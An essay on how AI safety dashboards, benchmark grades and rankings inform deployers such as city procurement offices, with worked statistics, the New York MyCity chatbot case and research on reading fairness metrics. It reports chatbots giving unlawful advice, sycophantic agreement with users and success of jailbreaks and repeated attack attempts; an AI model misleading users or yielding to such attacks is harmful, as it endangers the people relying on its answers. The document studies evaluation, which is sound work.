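# Safety dashboards and the judgment of AI deployers: calibrated decisions or checkbox assurance

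## What safety dashboards show, who uses them and what a good decision would look like

Organisations that use artificial intelligence often buy or license it. The person who approves the purchase may see only a summary of the system's test results, such as a score, a rank, a coloured grade or a badge. "Safety dashboard" is a broad name for any display that condenses test results or compliance status into a few such marks for a decision maker. Researchers still know fairly little about how these displays affect the judgment of non-specialists, who may become better informed or only more confident.

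The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the European Union's AI Act, defines providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. A city that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name would seem to be both. But in relation to the company whose language model the chatbot runs on, the city is in the usual position of a deployer, because it did not build the model and learns most of what it knows about it from others.

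### What a city office can see

Suppose a city office wants a chatbot to answer questions from shopkeepers and tenants about local rules. Cities are a good example because they depend heavily on suppliers. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities, five of which could not develop their own AI.

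The office might start in a cloud company's catalogue, such as Microsoft's, which lets customers sort models by quality, safety, cost and throughput. It might then look up a model's grade on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons, a consortium with members from industry, universities and civil society, describes how it grades chatbots. It sends each chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts per language, covering 12 categories of hazard. Other AI models judge the answers, and the share of harmful ones determines the chatbot's grade on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent.

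The provider will probably have published its own results, often as benchmark scores in the report on a new model. It may also supply a model card, a short standard document on a model's intended use, training data, measured performance and limits. The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of public agencies, has a similar document for American local governments called the AI FactSheet, which is a questionnaire for vendors. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described its contents as "AI nutrition facts". On Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, for instance, the vendor has to state what data it used to test the system and under what conditions.

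If the office subscribes to a testing or governance platform, it also gets a status page. Dreadnode, whose software attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, provides a detailed example in its *Overview Dashboard*. The dashboard shows a single risk level, from Low to Critical, at the top. Near it is the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful answer from the model. A bar further down shows successful attacks in red, partly successful ones in yellow and those the model resisted in green.

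The risk level, the attack success rate and the AILuminate grade are summary metrics, which combine many test results into a single number or grade. Grades and colours depend on thresholds, the values at which a score changes its label. On Dreadnode's scale, a finding that scores 0.69 is medium severity and one that scores 0.70 is high. MLCommons ties most of its thresholds to a reference system. A chatbot is graded Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference. If the reference gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts, chatbots with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% would both be Good, while one with a rate of 3.1% would be Fair.

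### The decisions a summary may feed

An office can consult the same safety dashboard when choosing a model, deciding whether to launch, adding safeguards and considering whether to shut the service down. These decisions need different information, and New York City has had to make all four about one chatbot.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts most of the history of New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform, reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the foundations alone, and launched it in autumn 2023. When reporters tested it the following spring, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" but left it online, according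 to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Officials then added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would take. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" while looking for savings, and it was offline by 4 February 2026. His spokesperson said the idea of shutting it down came from a member of his transition team who had read the reporting.

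The Markup did not report what test results the officials had in 2023, so its account isn't evidence that a dashboard misled them. The episode does show that an office needs different information for each decision. A ranking can help it choose between two models. Before launch, it needs to know how often the finished chatbot gets the city's rules wrong and whether that error rate is tolerable. To choose safeguards, it needs to know what kinds of errors the chatbot makes, because a filter for abusive language won't stop bad employment advice. To stop in time, it needs a threshold for withdrawal set in advance and figures from actual use, which no ranking made before the purchase can contain. In New York, journalists and a budget gap prompted the decision to stop.

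### The question the test answered

Broadly, a deployer wants to know whether a system is safe for its own users and task. The AILuminate grade measures only how often a chatbot produces harmful content in reply to a single artificial prompt, compared with certain reference models. MLCommons acknowledges that it does not test whether answers are accurate and that a system could in principle do well by producing nothing useful. It describes a good grade as a sign that a system is relatively safe, "not that it is risk free". An official could read an Excellent grade correctly and still learn nothing from it about whether the chatbot's answers on tips match the city's rules.

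A second gap, easier to overlook, is that the graded system may differ from the one deployed. MLCommons grades a complete, fixed configuration and treats any change that affects the path from prompt to response as a new system. If a city adds its own instructions to a model and connects its own documents, the grade doesn't cover what residents will use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

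At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University warned against assuming that a system for one context will work in another. She gave the example of the driverless-car company Cruise, which expanded to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. Another panellist, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society, pointed out that wrong answers from the New York chatbot can hurt workers and renters. When an employer or landlord violates their rights, they have to know the law and file a complaint before it protects them. The deployer's question should therefore cover more than "our users", since some of the people at risk never use the chatbot.

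People who work with benchmarks professionally seem to know most of this. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 of them, in research, product development and policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but in product and policy work few would base an important decision on a score. A poor score could rule a model out, but deciding to deploy one took more than a good score. One engineer likened a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a bad way to compare the health of two people. Another interviewee grew "very nervous" when colleagues declared a product ready for launch because of a benchmark result. Most of the interviewees were engineers and researchers, and several built tests themselves, so their caution is no evidence that a purchasing officer who sees only the grade will be cautious too.

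### Assurance and checkbox assurance

Assurance is the evidence and checking meant to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and lists dashboards as one way to communicate. The aim is what it calls justified trust, or trust based on reliable evidence. In this scheme a dashboard comes at the end of the process and can be no better than the measuring and evaluating before it. Buyers cannot assume that this earlier work was done well. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British assurance market at over 524 and describes the quality of their goods and services as unclear.

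In checkbox assurance, completing a document or check replaces the inquiry it was meant to record. The AI FactSheet shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Agencies wanted the form for due diligence and risk assessment. Vendors often saw it as marketing or a low-risk obligation, and their answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that an agency would need. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to interpret the answers. Vendors must submit a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members, so they have a reason to fill in every box even if their answers lack detail.

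Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheet useful for starting a conversation between vendor and agency, and they recommend it as an entry point to further evaluation. The failure occurs when an agency files the completed form as though it were the evaluation.

### The case for summaries

Most deployers cannot read the underlying results in place of a summary. An official test in the AILuminate series involves 12,000 prompts in one language, and MLCommons keeps the individual prompts secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Even with the transcripts, a purchasing officer would need weeks and some expertise to interpret them. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons said the grades were meant to be "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", which is a reasonable aim.

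Johnson and colleagues give a fairly bleak picture of how cities choose AI tools when no safety summary is available. Cost was central to purchasing decisions, and sales representatives shaped officials' views through demonstrations. Employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask. Several employees said vendors did not volunteer basic facts, and one team bought a chatbot service without raising the issue of inaccurate answers with the vendor. Cities commonly had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, so they could not first try it on local questions. Cheap tools often escaped review because employees in some cities could buy them with a purchasing card without telling anyone. For a purchase like that, a safety rank in a catalogue may well be the only evidence of risk that anyone sees.

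A shared test also gives every candidate model the same questions, unlike a demonstration, and a very poor result can let the buyer rule out a model with almost no effort. François and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the system, but they still strongly recommend that developers consult safety benchmarks and leaderboards when selecting a model. These are good reasons to want a summary, but it takes a particular kind of evidence to show whether the current ones lead to better decisions.

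### Telling calibration from false confidence

Decisions are calibrated when the deployer's confidence matches how often the systems prove fit for the use in question. If an office is 90 per cent sure of each system it approves, about nine in ten should turn out fit. Confidence is false when it rises without a matching rise in the accuracy of the decisions.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers show purchasing officers 100 systems, each with a green grade. Eighty are fit for the intended use and 20 are not. For some of the 20, the grade is wrong because the automated judge missed harmful answers. For the others, the grade does not apply because the test was in English and the residents write in Spanish. One officer approves all 100 and is 95 per cent sure each time that the system is fit. Another reads what the test covered, approves the 80 and refuses the 20.

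If the researchers had used only the 80 fit systems, both officers would have scored 100 per cent, and the data would not show which officer used judgment and which followed the colour. With all 100 systems, the first officer, who approved every one, is right 80 per cent of the time but 95 per cent confident. To show that the grade caused this overconfidence, the researchers also need officers who saw no grade. If those officers also approved everything but were only 70 per cent confident, then the grade raised confidence by 25 points without improving accuracy.

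An officer who approved all 100 systems with exactly 80 per cent confidence would be calibrated overall, because 80 of them are fit, but would be unable to tell a fit system from an unfit one. A study therefore has to report separately on cases where the summary is right and cases where it is wrong or does not apply. A useful display makes readers less confident in the second group. The study also has to include the first group, because an officer who refused every system would catch all 20 unfit ones but also reject the 80 fit ones.

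Research on how people use AI advice uses much the same test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of opinion. Raees and Papangelis observe that someone who always follows a highly accurate system will perform well but is merely complying. Trust ratings do not measure this ability either, because a person may trust a system that agrees with them without having assessed its advice.

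These experiments only partly match a deployer's situation. Their participants accept or reject an AI system's advice on particular tasks, whereas a deployer approves a whole system and the "advice" is the grade. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who, like many buyers, lack expertise, but who have no budget to defend or contract to sign. The logic of the test still applies to deployers. A survey in which officials rate a dashboard as clear, satisfying or trustworthy cannot show whether it improved their decisions, because the officer who approved all 100 systems might also have rated it highly.

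## How test results become one score, and what is lost

An official has to know how testers arrived at a green grade to judge whether it applies to a particular chatbot. The testers choose which hazards to test, write prompts for each one, set up the model and collect its answers. A person or another model judges each answer, and a pass rule turns the judgment into a one or a zero. The testers then average the ones and zeros. They compare the average with a threshold to assign a colour or grade, and with other models' averages to assign a rank. Each step discards something a deployer might want to know. The early losses are the hardest to notice because the final result doesn't show them.

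### Hazards and prompts

The safety leaderboard in Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, covers a fairly short list of hazards. Microsoft announced it in June 2025 and still labels it a preview. Microsoft says in its documentation that it uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, as a stand-in for model safety. It publishes three HarmBench rankings, for standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour that depends on context, and copyright violations. All three use the attack success rate, so lower is better. A fourth ranking uses a dataset called ToxiGen to measure how well a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, so higher is better. A fifth uses WMDP to measure knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so a high score is bad for safety even though it means the model answered more questions correctly.

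AILuminate's 12 categories are broader, but they still omit some hazards, and how a model handles those has no effect on the average. MLCommons excludes hazards such as bias that take more than one prompt to emerge. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for the French version of the test, defines the "specialized advice" category as legal, medical, financial and electoral advice that comes without a disclaimer. By that definition, a wrong answer about employees' tips would seem to pass if the chatbot also told the shopkeeper to consult a lawyer.

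The prompts for each hazard are a small sample of what people might type. MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" in its results, partly because its experts had to choose from infinitely many possible prompts. The experts also wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, which real requests often are not.

Foundry's prompts are simpler still, because Microsoft sends HarmBench's requests without any attack strategy. Despite its name, the leaderboard's attack success rate therefore measures how often a model complies with plain harmful requests. Models are much worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. When MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks, none scored as well as it did on the ordinary safety test.

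### The model as tested and the model as used

Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the model. For the HarmBench rankings, Microsoft switches off Foundry's guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests and answers. A customer who leaves the filters on will probably see fewer harmful answers than the score suggests, and a customer whose users try jailbreaks will probably see more. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

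Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much safety scores change when the same model runs in a different setup. A scaffold is software around a model that splits up its task, gives it tools or checks its answers. The study covered six models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered the same questions in four setups:

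- a direct call, with the question and nothing else;
- a "ReAct" loop, in which the model alternated between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator;
- a critic setup, in which a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer and the first copy could revise it;
- a "map-reduce" setup, in which the model broke the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered those without seeing the original, and a final call combined the answers.

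The 2,617 questions came from four public benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A third tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, added the sycophancy questions in an addendum, and analysed 60,112 responses after exclusions.

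On average, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The drops with ReAct and the critic were within two percentage points, the margin Gringras had set in advance as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

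The averages hide much larger changes. Under map-reduce, the TruthfulQA score fell by 19.3 points, while the score on the refusal questions rose by 8.4. The average sycophancy score moved by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when called directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled figure would therefore mislead a deployer using either model.

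Some of the apparent loss of safety probably comes from how it was measured. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce setup usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models. Four of the models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

In a separate experiment, five models answered matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On bias, they gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple choice and 99.2% in open-ended form. On sycophancy, the rates were 33.7% and 53.3%, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form. The two forms needed different scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap. A buyer who saw only one of the two rankings would not know that the other existed.

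The study used plain versions of common scaffold designs, not commercial products. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and without Opus the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points. The exact size of the losses may therefore differ in a real service, but the study shows that the gap between the graded system and the deployed one can be large.

### Judges and pass rules

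Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so testers usually have another model judge them. When harmful answers are rare, even small errors by the judge can greatly distort the score. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would score 2.9%, mostly from false alarms. A model that does so on 2% of prompts would score 3.8%. The second model fails twice as often, but its score is only about 30% higher. MLCommons says the judge's error rates in the first draft of its jailbreak benchmark were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

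An earlier version of Gringras's study used keywords to detect refusals, and a language model later judged the same 11,622 responses. Agreement between the two methods was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. It flagged 39.3% of the sub-answers it checked as leaking harmful information, while the model judge flagged 4.4%. A second model agreed with the first on about 95% of the responses both had judged, which is encouraging, though two models can make the same mistake.

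Pass rules can also go wrong through simple programming mistakes. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras's scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the model's choice of answer. When a model began "I can determine that...", the program recorded the choice as I. With this mistake, two products scored 48 points apart on a test of factual recall, and correcting it reduced the gap to 15. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers, which a dashboard user usually can't do.

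Even a correct program needs a rule for answers it can't interpret. Gringras found that Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce on the multiple-choice questions if these answers counted as unsafe, and 10.7 if they were left out. Both rules are defensible, because an unreadable answer fails someone who needed an answer but may reveal little about the model's safety.

The pass rule also fixes how many tries an attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per try, that is 63% after 100 tries. Real tries are seldom independent, so the single-try figure isn't enough to calculate the long-run one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) collected published safety results for ten models and rescaled them from 0 to 1, with higher values better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 for resisting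 one attempt and 0.37 for resisting 100. A dashboard that reports only the 0.95 leaves out the risk from repeated attempts.

Repeated testing matters for ordinary questions too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

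The test measures correctness on elementary tasks, not safety, and Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how reliable a chatbot would be in a city office. But any single-try average has the same weakness. A 3% failure rate might mean that a chatbot always fails on the same 3% of questions, or that it fails on any question 3% of the time. The city could deal with the first problem by blocking a few topics. With the second, a correct answer on Monday would be weak evidence that the chatbot would answer the same question correctly on Tuesday.

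### Averages and sampling error

Once every answer is a pass or a fail, the attack success rate is simple to calculate. If *x* of *n* prompts draw a harmful answer, the rate and its standard error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{x}{n}, \qquad SE(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far the rate would typically move if the testers drew another *n* prompts of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the rate.

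Suppose two models face the same test, with 200 prompts in each of five hazard categories.

| Category | Harmful answers, Model A | Harmful answers, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1%) | 10 (5%) |
| 2 | 2 (1%) | 10 (5%) |
| 3 | 2 (1%) | 10 (5%) |
| 4 | 2 (1%) | 10 (5%) |
| 5 | 32 (16%) | 10 (5%) |
| All 1,000 prompts | 40 (4%) | 50 (5%) |

Model A ranks as the safer one, by 4% to 5%. Its standard error is 0.62 points and Model B's is 0.69. For the gap between them, the squares of the standard errors add up:

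$$SE(\hat{p}_B-\hat{p}_A) = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0093$$

The gap is 1 point, with a standard error of 0.93 and a 95% interval from −0.8 to +2.8, so the results are compatible with B being the safer model overall.

That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both models answered the same prompts, a tester could compare them prompt by prompt, which often reduces the standard error. But even if the two models' failures overlapped as much as the counts allow, the standard error would be 0.73 points and the interval would still include zero, so the ranking would remain uncertain. With independent samples, each model would need about 3,300 prompts for a gap of this size to exceed the margin of error.

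In the fifth category, A fails on 16% of prompts and B on 5%. This gap of 11 percentage points has a standard error of 3.0, so it is almost certainly real. The ranking leaves it out, while the difference it does show may be noise.

An average also assigns weights, even if no one chose them. Here each category counts for a fifth of the total, as if a fifth of the harmful requests a deployer receives will fall into each. If the fifth category's share of those requests is *w*, Model A's expected failure rate is 1% + 15% × *w*, while Model B's stays at 5%. The two are equal when *w* is 4/15, or about 27%. If the fifth category is self-harm, a helpline for teenagers could easily be above that point, where Model B is the better choice despite its worse average, while a shopkeepers' chatbot could easily be well below it, where Model A is better. The average also treats every failure as equally serious,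 which few deployers would accept if asked.

Testers often leave out the margin of error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The formula breaks down when a model has no failures, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this case. After *n* prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit approximates the failure rate *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 300 prompts the limit is 1%, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts would get through all 300 without a failure in roughly one test out of 20.

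If the upper limit on its failure rate is one per cent, a chatbot whose dashboard shows "no failures found" could still give a harmful answer every ten days. A chatbot that answers 1,000 questions a day answers 365,000 a year. If one question in 100 resembles the test prompts, 3,650 of them are risky, and up to about 37 of the answers could be harmful. If every question resembled the test prompts, the limit would be 3,650 harmful answers. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number could also be zero.

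The same limitation affects individual categories even in very large tests. If MLCommons spreads its 12,000 prompts evenly over its 12 hazards, each hazard gets 1,000. A chatbot with no failures in one hazard could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% for it, three times the MLCommons limit of 0.1% for an Excellent grade.

Combining several tests in one score adds a further problem, because the inputs may be missing or not comparable. In the *EvalSafetyGap* audit, Ulurmak and Kurban scored each of the ten models on seven indicators: capability, resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and openness to audit. The numbers came from model cards, safety reports and independent tests that used different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts. Putting them all on a scale from 0 to 1 made them look comparable but did not remove these differences.

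Many of the 70 numbers weren't direct measurements either. Ulurmak and Kurban flag 13 as estimates in their table of scores. In a second table, which lists the type of public source for each number, they label 27 as estimated, and they treat the two labels as distinct. According to the second table, only two of the ten models had a reported result for 100 attempts, arguably the most informative safety indicator for a public service.

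The composite safety score in Ulurmak and Kurban's audit works out as the plain average of the six indicators other than capability, two of which concern disclosure rather than behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.775 and Llama 4 scores 0.610. Without the two disclosure indicators, the scores are 0.745 and 0.665, so about half of the gap comes from what the companies publish and let others inspect. Llama 4 scores higher for resisting 100 attempts, 0.52 against 0.37, though its figure is an estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban assembled the audit to illustrate such problems, and they recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately.

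A missing input can reverse a ranking. In Gringras's results for direct calls, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest pooled safety rate, 89.6%, and Opus 4.6 is second with 85.2%. But Gringras had to exclude Gemini's answers on sycophancy because they came from an older version of the model. Every other model did worst on that benchmark. Excluding it for Opus too raises Opus's rate to about 94%, above Gemini's. Gringras labels the Gemini figure as based on three benchmarks, but a dashboard that shows one number per model could easily omit that label.

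### Grades, colours and thresholds

Most AILuminate grades compare a system with a reference, which MLCommons creates by combining the results of the two safest "accessible" models on its own test. Accessible models have published weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A Good grade means that a system's safety is competitive with the current state of the art. An unchanged chatbot could therefore drop a grade if the reference models improved, and a carelessly built one could be graded Good if the whole industry were careless. Only the top grade has a fixed requirement, which is fewer than 0.1% harmful answers. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system met it in either the main test or the jailbreak test.

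Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts in every category. Models A and B would then both be rated Good overall, at 1 and 1.25 times the reference's rate. This improves on the ranking, which makes a one-point gap look meaningful. By category, B would be rated Good in all five, while A would be Very Good in four and Poor in the fifth, where it gives harmful answers four times as often as the reference.

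MLCommons does publish a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could find that Poor grade, but a less careful one might see only the overall grade in an advertisement. Its publicity rules let companies state the overall grade without the grade for the worst hazard, as long as they give the language, the benchmark's name and version, the system and the date they retrieved the result.

Relative thresholds are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose again that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 2% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate is 1% for the reference and 2% for a chatbot, the chatbot fails twice as often and should be graded Fair. But the measured rates would be 2.9% and 3.8%, a ratio of 1.3, so the chatbot would be graded Good. False alarms add a similar amount to every system's measured failure rate, which shrinks the ratio between them.

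Gringras proposes a colour-coded scorecard with no overall score. It is a grid of safety benchmarks against deployment setups, with a stamp that records how the testers worked. The colours show changes from the direct call. Green means a gain or a loss of up to two percentage points, amber a loss of between two and five, and red a larger loss. On the pooled results, ReAct and the critic setup would be green and map-reduce red.

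The colour depends on the measured change and ignores its margin of error, so green does not establish that a setup is harmless. Opus 4.6 lost 2.0 points in the ReAct loop, which puts it on the border between green and amber, where a few answers would decide the colour. Pooling the models creates a worse problem because it can hide a large loss in one of them. Sycophancy under map-reduce would be green for the pooled models, which changed by +0.4 points, but deep red for Opus, which lost 16.8. Gringras therefore pairs the pooled grid with one that shows each model separately.

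The scorecard also gives a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. Here it estimates how many queries it takes for a setup to produce one more unsafe answer than a direct call would. It is one divided by the change in the failure rate, which for map-reduce is 1/0.073, or about 14. An operator can divide the expected traffic by this number to estimate how many extra unsafe answers the setup would produce, which can't be done with a colour.

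The number for map-reduce is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of 12 to 16. For the ReAct loop Gringras reports 133, but the interval for the underlying change runs from 0.2 to 1.2 points. Because dividing by a small, uncertain change magnifies the uncertainty, the number could be anywhere from about 83 to 500. The figure of 14 for map-reduce also applies only to this mix of benchmark questions, in which an "unsafe" answer could be a stereotype, a common misconception or undue agreement with the user. It does not mean that a city with 1,400 queries a day would get 100 extra harmful answers from a map-reduce system.

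### Whether a rough rank is better than none

People who build these summaries could accept most of this and still defend them. They might say that no measurement is perfect, and that without a safety ranking buyers will rely on price and sales demonstrations. On this view, a rough ranking is worth having if it guides buyers better than those do.

The defence is quite strong as far as sampling error goes. If the true failure rates were the observed 4% and 5%, Model A would rank ahead in about 86% of new samples of 1,000 prompts. The ranking fails the usual test of statistical significance, but a buyer who must choose between the two models today would still get a lower failure rate on average by following it than by tossing a coin.

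Rankings are more stable when the gaps between scores are larger. Safety rankings could copy a check used in *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science. *FrontierMat* resampled its problems 10,000 times to see how often the order of five general-purpose models changed. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the resamples, and the two GPT-6 models stayed ahead of the other three in 94%. The check takes computing time but requires no new answers from the models.

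*FrontierMat* also shows that a leaderboard can rank models by score differences that mean nothing. Two models from the Qwen family scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, which had become too easy to separate them, but they were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*. Microsoft warns that many safety benchmarks have the same problem, known as saturation.

Resampling accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected. It keeps the hazards, the setup and the judge fixed, and those may matter more. Gringras estimated how far a model's composite score would hold up if testers had chosen other benchmarks and setups, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models in the calculation, that interval is too wide to show that composites are useless, but Gringras concludes that it is also too wide to support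 using one to decide on a deployment.

Gringras also found that differences between models that held across benchmarks accounted for 1.5% of the variation in the answers, while differences that depended on the benchmark accounted for 1.9%. How safe a model was compared with the others therefore depended at least as much on the kind of safety being tested as on the model itself.

The defence therefore holds only for some deployers. A deployer whose risks resemble the benchmark's mix gains something from even a noisy rank. But if more than 27% of a deployer's risky requests fall in Model A's weak category, the ranking will usually put the wrong model first, and the deployer would do better to flip a coin, which would be right half the time. Deployers cannot tell from the rank alone which group they are in.

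Ranks are more reliable for ruling models out. A third model that failed on 20% of the same 1,000 prompts would be 16 points behind Model A, more than ten times the standard error, and only a very unusual mix of requests could make it the better choice. Absence from a ranking is harder to interpret. MLCommons' results page for the French test lists three systems with grades and three without, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia. The providers of the ungraded systems had prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out.

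Microsoft advises customers to consider safety scores alongside quality scores, especially for public-facing services. Foundry's trade-off charts can help by plotting models on two measures at once, but each model is still a single point, so the chart doesn't show which category the model is weak in. Microsoft also cautions that no single open-source benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that the results may overestimate or underestimate how a model performs in practice. It directs customers to evaluate models on their own data for evidence about a particular use. In New York, that would have meant prompts about tips, housing vouchers and cash payments.

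## How non-specialists read risk and fairness figures

Even a well-made score can mislead a deployer if the person who reads it draws the wrong conclusion. Researchers have tested how people without technical training read such figures, but their experiments measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse. One is whether people understand the figure, which researchers can check with factual questions. The others are whether people like the display or find it clear, whether they trust the system it describes, and whether they make good decisions, such as choosing the system that works best.

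### Understanding a fairness rule and agreeing with it

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's results or errors across groups of people. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether members of the American public could follow some common ones. They replaced the formulas with a story about a hiring manager who had to obey a rule in order to be fair. There were four rules:

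- Demographic parity: women's share of the job offers must equal their share of the applicants.
- Equal false positive rates: unqualified women and unqualified men must be equally likely to receive an offer.
- Equal false negative rates: qualified women and qualified men must be equally likely to miss out on one.
- Equalised odds: both kinds of error must be equally common for women and men.

One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Under demographic parity, it doesn't. If 40 of 100 applicants are women and the manager has ten offers to make, four must go to women, even if the ten most qualified applicants include two women or five.

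In the first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 right on average. Seven of the questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so someone who guessed every answer would get about four right. Of the 146 who said how they had answered, 57 had relied at least partly on their own idea of the right decision rather than the rule alone. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, compared with about seven for those who used only the rule. An official who reads that a hiring tool passed a "fairness" check could easily substitute their own idea of fairness for the one the check used.

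In the second survey, 349 people each saw one of the four rules, now with pictures, and earned 53% of the available points on average. Equal false negative rates was the hardest rule, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity after allowing for education. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

The ranking of the rules is less reliable than it looks, because the groups were in effect scored on different tests. The nine questions did not work well together as a single measure, so Saha and colleagues dropped the worst-fitting ones separately for each rule. That left eight questions for equalised odds and only four for equal false negative rates.

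Both surveys asked people how confident they were that they could apply the rule. In the first, more confident people tended to score higher. In the second, confidence was unrelated to the score, although at least half of the participants said they knew how to apply the rule. If officials are trained to read a fairness dashboard and then asked whether they understood it, many who say yes are likely to be unreliable judges of their own understanding.

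People who understood the rules better also liked them slightly less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second survey, where understanding had a correlation of −0.11 with both liking the rule and agreeing with it. Each correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation.

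Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a fairness rule may also see what it sacrifices. More worryingly, the people who understand a flawed rule least may be the least likely to object to it. The surveys can't show what caused the link between understanding and objecting, but they don't support the idea that an official who is happy with a fairness metric has probably understood it. They measured understanding and opinions of the rule, not decisions about whether to trust or use a hiring system.

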